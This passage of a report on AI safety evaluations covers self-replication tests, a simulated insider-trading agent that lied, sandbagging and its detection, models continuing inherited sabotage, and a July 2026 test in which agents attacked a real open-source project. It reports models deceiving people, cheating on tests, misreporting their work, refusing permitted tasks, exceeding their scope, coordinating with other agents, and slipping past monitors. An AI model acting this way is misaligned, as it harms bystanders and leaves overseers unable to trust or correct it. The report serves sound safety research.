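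The researchers gave each system ten trials. Success rates rose with model size, from 10% for a model with 14 billion parameters (a model's adjustable numbers) to 70% for one with 123 billion. A 10% rate means one success in ten trials, so the claim that a system "can" replicate is closer here to saying that it succeeds at least once in ten attempts (pass@10) than that it succeeds reliably.

These systems most likely succeeded where OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's stronger models had done poorly because the tests were different. Pan and colleagues used openly available models whose weights the agent could already access. The target was a device the agent could also access, which the researchers had set up in a virtual environment on their own server. The agent did not have to earn money, pass an identity check, defeat a security team or stay hidden for weeks. In RepliBench's terms, Pan and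 colleagues mainly tested replicating onto new computers.

Pan and colleagues had reason to choose models with open weights. An agent built on a closed model, which users can reach only through the developer's servers, cannot make an independent copy of itself unless it first obtains the weights. If the developer shut down the servers, the agent and its supposed copies would stop. The researchers also criticised OpenAI and Google DeepMind for publishing too little about their scaffolding for others to reproduce the tests, and released their own scaffolding.

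*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, a review from October 2026, judged the Fudan study weak evidence for autonomous replication and RepliBench weak evidence against it. It called the overall evidence speculative and conflicting. Much of the conflict arises because the two studies define replication differently. A model could copy itself to a prepared machine, as in the Fudan tests, and still be unable to escape from a developer and survive on the internet, which is the ability the institute was assessing. The review also found that neither study showed sustained replication against a realistic series of obstacles.

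A later experiment added one of those obstacles. In May 2026 Palisade Research's *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* reported that agents had broken into other computers and copied a model onto them. Palisade, an AI safety group in California, did not tell the agents what weaknesses the target computers had. In some runs the copy then attacked the next computer. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* described one agent that spread through computers in four countries, taking about 50 minutes per successful move.

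The success rate reached 81% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 33% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, up from a best rate of about 6% a year earlier. Neither model copied itself, because the agents had no access to their own weights. Palisade instead had them install Qwen, an openly available model from the Chinese company Alibaba. This would not count as self-replication under the Fudan definition, because the agents installed a different model. The 81% rate measures how often Opus succeeded in breaking in and installing a model. To escape, Opus would also have to obtain its own weights, which Anthropic protects.

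A Qwen model with 27 billion parameters copied itself in 33% of attempts, using a single specialised processor. A larger model from the previous Qwen generation succeeded in only 6–19%. These rates are lower but more relevant to whether anyone could stop the copies, because no company can shut down a model that is already free to download.

Palisade also built a simulator in which Opus produced 13,000 copies in 12 hours. The simulation assumed an unlimited supply of targets as weak as those in the experiment, and Palisade presented the result as an upper limit. The agents in the experiment had been told which machines to attack, but an agent outside the experiment would have to find vulnerable computers that were also powerful enough to run the model.

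Euronews' *AI models can hack computers and self replicate onto new machines* (2026) quoted the researchers as saying that autonomous AI self-replication was "no longer hypothetical". Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* quoted Jamieson O'Reilly, an expert in offensive cybersecurity, who was less impressed. He compared the test environments to "soft jelly" and thought that even moderate monitoring in a company's network would make the results look much less frightening. He added that an agent would have to send about 100 gigabytes through the network each time it broke into a new machine, which defenders would be likely to notice.

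Jeff Watkins, chief AI officer at the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, argued in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* that models as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos need too many resources to spread in this way. He was more worried about criminals using agents to speed up familiar attacks. His objection about size is weaker for the 27-billion-parameter Qwen than for the largest models, and it will weaken further if smaller models continue to improve. Palisade's researchers made the same argument, warning that containment would become much harder once replication worked on cheap hardware.

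*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) distinguishes between people deliberately releasing a self-copying agent and an agent copying itself on its own initiative, and acknowledges that the second faces additional barriers. The experiment provides direct evidence about the first threat, at least against poorly defended computers, but much less about the second, because the researchers instructed the agents to replicate.

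### Copying without being told

Some academic groups have studied whether agents replicate when nobody asks them to. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) tested agents that were in charge of a service running on a computer cluster. Their instructions did not mention replication, and the test was whether they would start more copies of themselves when demand was high or computing power ran short. A later edition (2026) added an automatic process that periodically shut down some of the running copies.

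Starting extra copies is a normal way to keep a busy service running, so an agent that does this may be doing its job. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) therefore measures how often agents make more copies than the task requires, and how many more. It reports that significant risks were common among the more than 20 agents it tested. But the agents had legitimate control of the computers they used, so making too many copies was a much smaller step than breaking into somebody else's machines.

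Pan and colleagues reported that an agent working on an unrelated task found signs that people intended to shut the system down, and copied itself elsewhere without being explicitly told to. The researchers had built the scenario to see whether this could happen. The successful cases they reported are enough to refute the claim that current models would never do this, but not to estimate how often models would do it in ordinary use.

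Britain's AI Security Institute found no spontaneous harmful behaviour, including self-replication, in 2025 models. Its report somewhat confusingly defines self-replication as copying without an explicit prompt, although RepliBench measures whether agents can complete tasks they are given. The finding predates July 2026, when agents in one of the institute's tests took unrequested actions on the real internet.

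### What simulated tests miss

RepliBench scores may understate what models can do. Some models claimed to have finished tasks without doing anything. Others noticed that they were in a simulation and refused to continue, or skipped parts that seemed unethical. A model that refused or skipped parts might score higher once someone had removed its safeguards. Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, would be even harder to recognise.

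Evaluators may also fail to draw out a model's full capabilities. The institute often cannot further train the models it tests, and does not always design custom scaffolding for them. In its cyber tests, two weeks' work on one agent's tools and instructions raised the agent's success rate by nearly 10 percentage points. A criminal group or a hostile state with a particular target might spend much longer. METR similarly warned in 2023 that its results did not set an upper limit on the risk from a model.

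Other problems make the scores too high. A simulated cloud provider won't later close the agent's account for fraud, and a simulated donor can't call the police. Models also cheat on tests. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reported that the British institute had put five leading models through 475 test runs each and found that all five cheated. Some looked up answers online, and others tried to get information from the testing software. These were cyber tests, but a similar loophole in a replication task could make a model look more capable than it is.

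These errors cannot be reliably combined into a corrected score. Evaluators who want to show that a model is too weak to replicate mainly have to worry that it did not try hard enough or had poor tools. Missing defences and unintended shortcuts matter more when the aim is to show that a model could replicate in the real world.

In December 2025 the institute judged that models were unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions. They would have to complete several actions in sequence without being detected, and they were still weakest at the later stages. Two months later, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* reached a similar conclusion about loss of control in general, finding that current systems could not reliably combine the necessary abilities over long periods. In Palisade's later experiment, agents did combine several of these abilities, but only against weak targets and without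 having to hide.

Neither judgement rests on a test of the complete process against realistic defences. When it introduced RepliBench, the institute called such tests an important research direction and said they were hard to build because real systems are complex. It described its ControlArena project, which imitates an AI developer's internal systems and their security measures, as a first step.

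## Tests for deception, from a simulated trader to sabotage of safety research

Deception is harder to test for than replication because testers cannot see a model's goal. At the end of a replication test, they can check whether a working copy is running on the second computer. They can check whether a statement is false almost as easily, but a false statement counts as deception only if it serves the model's goal. A model that wrongly tells a user that a program works may be covering up a failure, or it may have misread an error message. To try to tell which, testers often read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer.

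Evaluators also have to distinguish a model's ability to deceive from its tendency to do so. Models can deceive when instructed to, so a test that orders a model to lie reveals little about what it does otherwise. Pushing a model to do its best, as evaluators do in replication tests, may change how honestly it behaves. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave well only during the test.

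### The trading agent at Bletchley

Apollo Research, a partner of Britain's AI Safety Institute, built an early demonstration of deception for the Bletchley summit in November 2023. Its researchers put a language model in charge of a fictional company's share portfolio in a text-only simulation. According to the institute, the agent could trade shares and send emails, and had to report its actions to a manager. The researchers made it aware that insider trading was illegal. Then a simulated employee wrote that poor results might bankrupt the company, and a simulated colleague passed on a tip about a merger that would sharply raise the price of one share.

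The agent bought the share 70% of the time. When the manager asked whether it had had inside information, it frequently gave a false answer. It had reasoned in a private notepad provided by the researchers that it was better not to admit to insider trading, so the false answers were probably not honest mistakes. The demonstration also showed that the agent could deceive even though nobody had told it to.

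The 70% figure is the rate of illegal trades in one scenario, which Apollo designed to tempt the agent. The institute gave no rate for lies. It warned that the demonstration was a single example and supported no conclusion about how likely such behaviour was in real use. To estimate that, researchers would have to know how often agents face similar pressure and opportunity, and how they behave when both are weaker.

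### Underperforming on purpose

The AI Security Institute has looked for sandbagging by asking models to do it and by searching records of old tests for models that did it unasked. When researchers ask for it, they typically tell a model to do badly on dangerous tasks but as well as it can on harmless ones. The institute wrote in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that models could sometimes do this, and could underperform subtly enough to fool automated monitors, especially on complex tasks. In its own tests, it got subtle sandbagging even from openly available models several generations behind the frontier.

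*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) describes an experiment that came closer to spontaneous sandbagging, because the researchers didn't ask the model for wrong answers. They did give it a reason to underperform. They gave it the goal of advancing mathematics, but told it that they would not deploy it if it answered more than half the questions correctly. The model did worse than it did without the warning, and wrote in its chain of thought that it needed to underperform.

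The institute tried two kinds of detector on models it had made to sandbag. A black-box monitor reads what a model writes, including its chain of thought. A white-box probe looks for signs of sandbagging in the model's internal activity, so testers need access to that activity to use it. On small models, the probes worked well on both easy and hard tasks, while the monitors became less accurate as the tasks got harder. Both lost accuracy on a larger model that had to use external tools. One possible reason is that models make more honest mistakes on hard tasks, and monitors sometimes confuse these with sandbagging. Sandbagging was also harder to detect when researchers trained a model to imitate a weaker one than when they instructed it to do badly.

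The institute looked for spontaneous sandbagging by running an automated monitor over more than 2,700 transcripts of its past tests. It found no model reasoning openly about underperforming on purpose, although a few noticed that they were in a test and acted differently. The monitor would have missed any intention a model did not write down, and models leave much out of their written reasoning. In an experiment that Summerfield and colleagues discuss, researchers gave models hints about the right answers to exam questions. The hints often changed the models' answers, but the models mentioned relying on them only 20–30% of the time.

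Asking a model about its cheating afterwards is an unreliable alternative. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports cheating rates from 7.8% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in the institute's cyber tests of July 2026. When the institute asked the models about their cheating, they described it as wrong less than half the time. This could be concealment, or the models may not have classed the shortcut as cheating, and it is impossible to tell which from their answers alone.

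### Sabotage of safety research

AI companies have their models do some of the research meant to keep later models safe. A model that did this work badly while pretending to help could make those later models more dangerous without the company noticing.

AISI shared its first results on this risk in November 2025. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5 and three Claude models: Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Opus 4.5. Each model worked as a research assistant in a simulated AI company. Its tasks included generating training data to make a model less inclined to preserve itself, and every scenario gave it chances to do the job badly. A separate model played the human user and simulated the responses of the company's software. The researchers varied the purpose of the research, the type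 of work, whether the tested model worked alone, and whether the research would change the tested model or a different one.

The researchers found no confirmed sabotage. An automated grader flagged some runs, but they read a sample of these and found only false alarms. Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often refused to help, sometimes on the grounds that self-preservation was legitimate for a model in certain circumstances. Sonnet 4.5 even refused to help the institute's staff format the scenario descriptions for their report. An open refusal is not deception, since the user knows the work wasn't done, but it limits what the test can show because a model that refuses a task has no opportunity to sabotage it.

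AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, published in April 2026, covers a larger set of 297 scenarios. The institute tested pre-release versions of Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, along with Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and had each model carry out whole tasks without human help. It again found no spontaneous sabotage. The objection about refusals applies less to this result because Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 almost never refused.

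The institute also added a test in which the sabotage had already begun. Researchers had another model start to sabotage a task, cut the record off partway through, and gave this partial record to the tested model as the history of its task. They checked whether the model reported and corrected the problem or carried on. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3%, and Opus 4.7 in none.

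Mythos Preview was also much more likely than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 to disguise what it was doing, though the institute does not know why. The institute looked at cases in which the history contained reasoning about sabotage and the model continued it. Mythos Preview's private reasoning did not match what it presented to the user in 65% of these cases, compared with 5–8% for the other two models.

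These figures matter when several models work on one project, because one might inherit another's sabotaged work. They do not estimate how often a model would start sabotage itself, for which the unprompted scenarios are more direct evidence. The institute thinks models that continue sabotage might also be more likely to start it in situations it has not tested, but it has not established this.

### Whether a model admits to being an AI

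Some questions about honesty are simpler to score because everyone knows the right answer, such as whether a model admits to being an AI when a person asks. In June 2026 AISI released a benchmark for this, described in *RealityTest* (2026). To base the benchmark on real confusion, the researchers surveyed 503 people in Britain, 63% of whom had at some point been unsure whether they were dealing with a human or an AI, mostly in customer service. They also read 50 Reddit threads to learn about rarer and more serious cases, such as financial scams and fake dating profiles.

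They then showed 784 people from 49 countries the end of an imaginary conversation and asked what they would say next to find out. They collected 3,152 typed or spoken replies in five languages. Only 31% asked directly. Others asked questions such as "Are you married?" or suggested a video call, and many asked nothing that would settle the matter. People's questions were also much more varied than a comparable set written by AI models.

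For the main comparison, the researchers used only the direct questions, because failing to answer those is the hardest to justify. They gave each model a role, such as a bank's customer service agent, but did not tell it whether to reveal that it was an AI. An automated grader sorted the replies into admissions, evasions and claims to be human. Only admissions counted as disclosure, so a low score does not necessarily mean that a model lied.

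According to *RealityTest*, AISI's summary of the results, the rate at which models admitted to being an AI ranged from 8% to 92% across the 17 text models and from 10% to 57% across the six speech models. Two models from the same company could differ greatly, with GPT-4o at 13% and GPT-5.1 at 86%. The wording of the question accounted for 26% of the variation among text models and 37% among speech models, compared with 18% and 10% for the choice of model. Models admitted to being an AI less often in scenarios about scams than in customer service, where a truthful answer would usually do the deployer less harm.

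The researchers then added the sentence "Never say you are AI" to the instructions of the three best models of each type. Disclosure fell to between 3% and 27%. Claude Opus 4.6, which had come close to 90% when it had no role to play, fell below 5%. A business could therefore make a model with an excellent score hide that it is an AI, even though the EU's AI Act and a California law require disclosure.

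In this last test, the models deceived people on someone else's orders. Wynne's *Is This a Bot?* tested eight leading models with and without such orders. All eight concealed that they were AIs when the operator told them to, and seven also claimed to be human without being told to when the task rewarded it. The second result is closer to the trading agent's behaviour, since the model's assigned goal gave it a reason to lie.

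RealityTest graded more than 1.7 million replies, enough to measure how much each condition mattered. Tests for sabotage use far fewer scenarios, and those scenarios are more elaborate. If the wording of a single question can change a model's honesty this much, small details of a sabotage scenario may matter too, and the institute has had much less opportunity to find out which ones do.

### When a model recognises the test

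All four models in the April 2026 sabotage tests could reliably tell AISI's scenarios from real use when asked to. This is the most serious problem for tests of deception. A model that recognizes a test may behave better than it would in real use, but it may also behave worse because it thinks its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

One way to measure evaluation awareness is to count how often models mention unprompted that they might be in a test. In Souly and colleagues' scenarios, the early version of Opus 4.5 did so in 12.7% of cases without a chain of thought and 17.1% with one. For Sonnet 4.5, the rates were 26.5% and 36.3%. GPT-5 never mentioned the possibility, but the institute could not read its chain of thought. The count includes passing remarks by models that went on to treat the situation as real.

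The rate of evaluation awareness can also change a great deal during training. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that it rose from 20% to 80% over the training of Sonnet 4.5. The paper also cites research on OpenAI's o3, which started to reason about the assessment itself during training meant only to make it more capable. Developers may therefore produce evaluation awareness without intending to.

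Counting how often models mention being tested gives only a minimum estimate of how often they are aware of it. Models that do not write out their reasoning mention tests less than 1% of the time, but they do not obviously behave as if they were unaware. Li and colleagues, two of whom work at AISI, therefore measured awareness by asking 12 models which of 746 records of conversations and coding sessions came from evaluations (413) and which from real use (333). Since models respond differently to different questions, the researchers chose up to five questions for each model from a list of 20.

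They scored the models by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen evaluation as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 at the top. At Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model scored higher than the company's older ones. The scores measure how well models can recognise a test when asked, but not how often they consider the question unprompted or whether they act on it.

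Every judging model rated records written by Claude models as more like real use than records written by GPT or Gemini models. A researcher who took all the real conversations from one company could therefore get misleading scores. Li and colleagues adjusted their results for this difference.

Testers can make their simulations more realistic, but they cannot remove the clue that a sensitive task provides. Souly and colleagues copied the tools and behaviour of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, and compared their simulation with records of AISI staff using the real product. On ordinary tasks, even the best model identified the simulation only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the tasks offered a chance to sabotage safety research, the models were much better at recognising the simulation, and they often explained that the situation was unusually sensitive.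 This would be less of a problem if models were equally suspicious of such tasks in real use, because they would then behave the same way in both settings.

In April 2026 AISI reported that, despite countermeasures, an agent inside one of its sandboxes had identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and worked out a timeline of some of the institute's research.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to give an assessment of a frontier model's alignment, meaning whether it reliably pursues the goals people intend. The model had mentioned being in a test so often that the evaluator considered the results unreliable. Researchers can sometimes reduce the effect of this awareness by altering a model's internal activity so that it behaves more as it would in use, but this requires much deeper access than a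 customer has.

### What a clean result proves

Even if no model could recognise a test, a clean result would not show that a model never deceives. Suppose a model deceives at a fixed rate p, and each run of the test is independent of the others. The chance of seeing no deception in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

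The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very close to −3. After 100 clean runs, testers can rule out rates above about 3% at this level of confidence, but not a rate of 2%. That may be too high for a product with many users:

| Clean runs | Highest rate still compatible with them | Deceptive acts at that rate in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 100,000 |
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
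| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |

If each of the 297 sabotage scenarios counts as one independent run, the April result is consistent with a sabotage rate of up to about 1% for each model. The search for sandbagging in 2,700 transcripts appears to limit the sandbagging rate to about 0.1%, but that limit covers only sandbagging the monitor could detect. If the monitor caught half of all cases, the limit would double to about 0.2%. The transcripts also came from different models, so one model could have sandbagged more often even if the average was low.

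Treating the sabotage scenarios as independent is also generous. Many of them combine the same few elements in different ways, so they are more alike than 297 unrelated jobs would be. More runs of this kind would narrow the estimate for these scenarios without showing how the model behaves in others.

The bound also assumes that the model behaves in use as it does in tests. A model might deceive people in 10% of real cases but recognise nine tests out of ten and behave perfectly in those. It would then deceive the testers in only 1% of runs, and would have about a 37% chance of completing 100 runs without deceiving them. If it did, the testers would report an upper bound of 3%, although the true rate was 10%. If the model recognised every test, no number of runs would reveal the problem.

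A case from Anthropic shows how a clean test result can mislead. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), the company's automated alignment tests detected no severe misalignment in a version of a model saved during training. In another simulation, the same version showed a strong tendency to take part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It isn't clear whether the model had recognised that it was being tested or whether the automated tests did not cover this kind of behaviour. More varied scenarios would help with poor coverage but do little against a model that recognises them all as tests.

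### Role-play and human motives

Some of the strongest criticism of these tests has come from within AISI. *Lessons from a Chimp*, written by twelve people at the institute, compares research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that people did not intend, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan, and her trainers took this as evidence that she could combine words creatively. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded every exchange between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers. He found that the trainers had unconsciously prompted the right signs, and that Nim's longest "sentence" was a string of repeated requests for an orange.

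Summerfield and colleagues argue that research on scheming has similar weaknesses. They say it relies too much on striking anecdotes, often lacks control conditions, and describes models in language that assumes human motives. In one well-known experiment, researchers told a model to achieve its goal "at all costs" and then recorded that it disabled an oversight mechanism. The model may simply have been following a badly worded order. Likewise, the trading agent may have been continuing a familiar story, because language models learn from countless accounts of people under pressure who cheat and cover it up. Its notepad does not settle the question, since researchers disagree about whether such reasoning shows how a model reaches its decisions.

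One answer is that a model can do harm without a motive. If a real company had given the trading agent a real account, the trades would have been illegal and the manager misinformed even if the agent was only playing a part. AISI's *Incident Report* disclosed that agents in a cyber test in July 2026 took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, so such conduct is not confined to fiction. But the motive still matters for predicting what a model will do. A model that imitates a dishonest trader might become honest if the story changed, while a model that consistently pursued a hidden goal would look for other ways to reach it.

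Summerfield and colleagues want stronger evidence because they take the risk of scheming seriously. They accept that there are good theoretical reasons to expect models to scheme, including the human schemes in their training data and the difficulty of specifying exactly what they should do.

The institute's later sabotage tests meet some of their demands, and the results support caution about inferring motives. Souly and colleagues ran versions of their scenarios in which the research would not change the tested model. If the Claude models had been refusing in order to protect themselves, they should have refused less often in these versions. On average they refused just as often, and the purpose of the research mattered more.

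## The British test of July 2026 in which agents acted on the live internet

In AISI's sabotage tests, published in April 2026, no model sabotaged research unprompted. In July 2026, agents tried to deceive real people during an AISI test of their hacking skills.

AISI ran the test to compare a new cyber range with an existing one, according to the incident report it published on 4 August. Cyber ranges are simulated networks built for practising attacks. Each agent had to break into the simulated network and find a protected piece of data. AISI ran the exercise 122 times across seven models, including 43 runs with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, a restricted model for cybersecurity work, and 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

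AISI gave the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous activity. Both choices were standard in its cyber tests at the time. With the filters on, AISI could not have told whether a model failed because it lacked a skill or because a filter had stopped it.

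Between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of the 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Most of the 19 were part of one long series by a single Mythos 5 agent.

### The worst run

The most serious run lasted 34.5 hours, according to a timeline reproduced in The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests*. After failing to get into the range, the agent searched the internet for anything related to the exercise. It found an open-source project on GitHub, a code-sharing site, because the project's name matched a word from the range's theme. A similar coincidence led it to a second developer. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reported that neither developer was connected to AISI or the test.

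The agent planned to hide malicious code in the project and wait for an automatic update to carry it into the range. In a supply-chain attack like this, the attacker reaches the target through software the target relies on. The plan could not have worked, because nothing in the range used the project as the agent supposed, but the code could have harmed the project's real users.

The agent submitted the malicious code, together with a genuine fix, to the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept. When a bystander warned publicly that the code was malicious, the agent denied it and altered its earlier activity to look harmless. It then used a second false identity to vouch for the code. It also sent messages and files to real people to persuade them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code. The maintainer refused the change, and AISI found no evidence that anyone was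 harmed.

Some agents also used one another's work. One left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Thubron reports in *Anthropic AI went rogue during a cyber test* that GPT-5.6 Sol put a malicious server online and broke into a GitHub account that another agent had created.

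On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring detected data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. By then, the unsanctioned activity had gone on for about three days.

### Autonomy and deception together

AISI considered the incident important because it had never seen the risks of autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. The trading agent at Bletchley had also lied without being told to, but its researchers had written the temptation into the scenario and simulated the manager it lied to, whereas AISI had not planned for an agent to encounter this maintainer.

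The two abilities also helped each other. The agent worked for more than a day without human help, which gave it time to research its targets and build false identities. The last obstacle was a person's judgement, which the agent could not have got past with technical skill alone.

AISI did not report that any agent copied itself or tried to break out of its sandbox. But RepliBench measures, among other abilities, whether agents can open accounts without human help. Agents in this test opened accounts and left them for later agents, so some of their work remained after their runs ended.

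### Did the agent think the people were real?

The agent's written reasoning was inconsistent. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes it as writing at one point, "It seems more likely that we're actually in 2026 and GitHub is genuinely real". But the agent called the developers "personas" and treated them as characters in the exercise. In August, AISI said it could not be certain when the agent understood that its actions had real effects.

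*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments that AISI later ran to find out how much of the agent's behaviour this mistake explained. During a long task, software periodically replaces the record of a model's work with a summary, so that the model has room to continue. The researchers took the summary from just before the agent submitted its code and added up to 16 pieces of information showing or suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Then they either let the model continue, with another model simulating the internet, or asked it about the maintainer.

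After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But when the researchers let it continue, it went on attacking in every sample, even with all 16 additions. After they added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 samples.

Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, it cited a file in the project containing instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. It sometimes argued that the exercise had to be solvable, so the maintainer must be part of the solution, which assumes that attacking the maintainer was the intended route. The researchers identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that let the model continue. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect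 that training rewarded models for reaching conclusions that helped them finish tasks. Their evidence for this is indirect, because they had no detailed information about Mythos 5's training.

Anthropic's own analysis also suggests that something particular to Mythos 5 contributed to the attack. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when the company replayed the run from a certain point, Mythos 5 began the GitHub attack 83% of the time, compared with 0–13% for three other models.

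The maintainer in AISI's replays was simulated, so a model that suspected this was right. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of their main analysis of the replays because it noticed the simulation too often, but they think the problem was small for Mythos 5.

These results bear on the argument by critics within AISI that a deceptive model may only be playing a part in a story. If Mythos 5 had attacked because it thought the maintainer was fictional, telling it that the maintainer was real should have changed its behaviour, but mostly it did not. There is also no sign of a hidden goal. The simplest explanation is that the model was too persistent in pursuing the task AISI had given it.

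### What 10 runs out of 122 can show

Ten runs out of 122 is 8.2%. If the runs were independent and alike, a standard method for small samples, the Wilson interval, would give a 95% range for the underlying rate. With p as the observed rate, n as the number of runs and z = 1.96, the range is:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For 10 runs out of 122, this gives 4.5% to 14.4%. But the runs were not alike. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) puts nine of the ten affected runs among the 43 with Mythos 5, which gives a very different picture for each group of models:

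| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 20.9% | 11.4–35.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.5–14.5% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0–8.0% |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 4.5–14.4% |

The pooled rate therefore depends on how AISI divided its runs among models. If all 122 runs had used Mythos 5, about 26 would have been affected at that model's observed rate, instead of 10.

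Even the separate rates are less certain than the intervals suggest. AISI used two ranges, and The Hacker News noted that AISI's report does not establish that the two models were tested under matching conditions. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without exceeding its scope. This may have encouraged it to look outside that scope, although some agents exceeded their scope even with correct instructions. Later agents also used accounts that earlier ones had left behind, so one run could influence another.

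These rates do not apply to ordinary use. AISI gave the agents a difficult hacking task, something most users never ask of an agent, and removed filters meant to block this kind of activity. The rate with the filters on is probably much lower, but AISI did not measure it.

### The simulated test of September 2026

AISI's next test of this behaviour involved no real internet access. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 simulated hacking exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Another AI model generated the result of every command the tested model gave. AISI again switched off the cyber classifiers.

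GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had not yet released, attempted a complete supply-chain attack on an out-of-scope target in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Some runs ended while a model was still trying to create a false identity, so longer runs might have produced higher rates.

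The researchers also tried adding the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope" to the instructions. In the ten scenarios that had most often provoked attacks, this reduced complete attacks from 26 out of 50 runs to 4 out of 49. Clear instructions evidently help a great deal, but they were not enough on their own to prevent every attack.

In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission to do something specific in 82% of runs. Each time, it received an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement. It treated this reply as approval in 44% of runs, sometimes after noting that no human had written it.

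Järviniemi and colleagues later used the simulation to compare eight models. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, Astra in 32% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. Among Anthropic's newer models, Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3% of runs and Opus 5.5 in none. This may be a real improvement, but the newer models were also much more likely to suspect that their conduct was being tested.

### What simulation and live access can each show

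Simulation let AISI change one sentence and measure the effect, repeat each scenario several times, and test a model before release without endangering anyone. A similar experiment on the live internet would have exposed real maintainers to dozens of attacks.

Its main weakness is that the model may not take it seriously. In 89% of runs in the October comparison, Astra wrote that the results of its commands were fabricated. It might have been more careful if it had believed that people could get hurt. But it sometimes attacked targets it had described as probably real, and some of its evidence for a simulation was wrong. It once dismissed a 64-character code as fake because it had counted 63 characters. Astra was also breaking its instructions whether or not the targets existed.

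The rates also depend on the scenarios, which AISI had a model write with guidance on what was likely to provoke an attack. The 29.2% rate therefore does not predict how often Astra would attack in a typical cyber test. Mythos 5's simulated rate of 60% is far above the 21% of live runs in which it took any unsanctioned action, though its rate was well above GPT-5.6 Sol's in both tests.

Live access can reveal behaviour that nobody thought to simulate. AISI built the September scenarios from attacks that had already happened, including its own incident, and it acknowledged that finding new kinds of failure was an unsolved problem. The July runs also showed how real people responded and showed that agents in separate runs could find one another. But AISI learned this by exposing people to its agents without their agreement. Testers can keep some realism by running real software on a closed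 network, where an agent can still do unexpected things but cannot reach outsiders.

### AISI's failure of containment

AISI stressed that no agent had escaped its sandbox. That is accurate, but the agents did not need to escape, because AISI had left internet access open. It already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations. The only tests without them were those in which it asked models with their filters off to attack computers.

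AISI admitted that it had accepted the risk of internet access with earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved. It also had no monitoring designed to watch these tests in real time. AISI said that making such discoveries in a "controlled evaluation" is exactly what it exists to do, but it was measuring hacking skill at the time, and the alert came from general network monitoring. A bystander and a maintainer had to deal with the malicious code, and AISI conceded that the margin between failure and success had been narrow in several cases.

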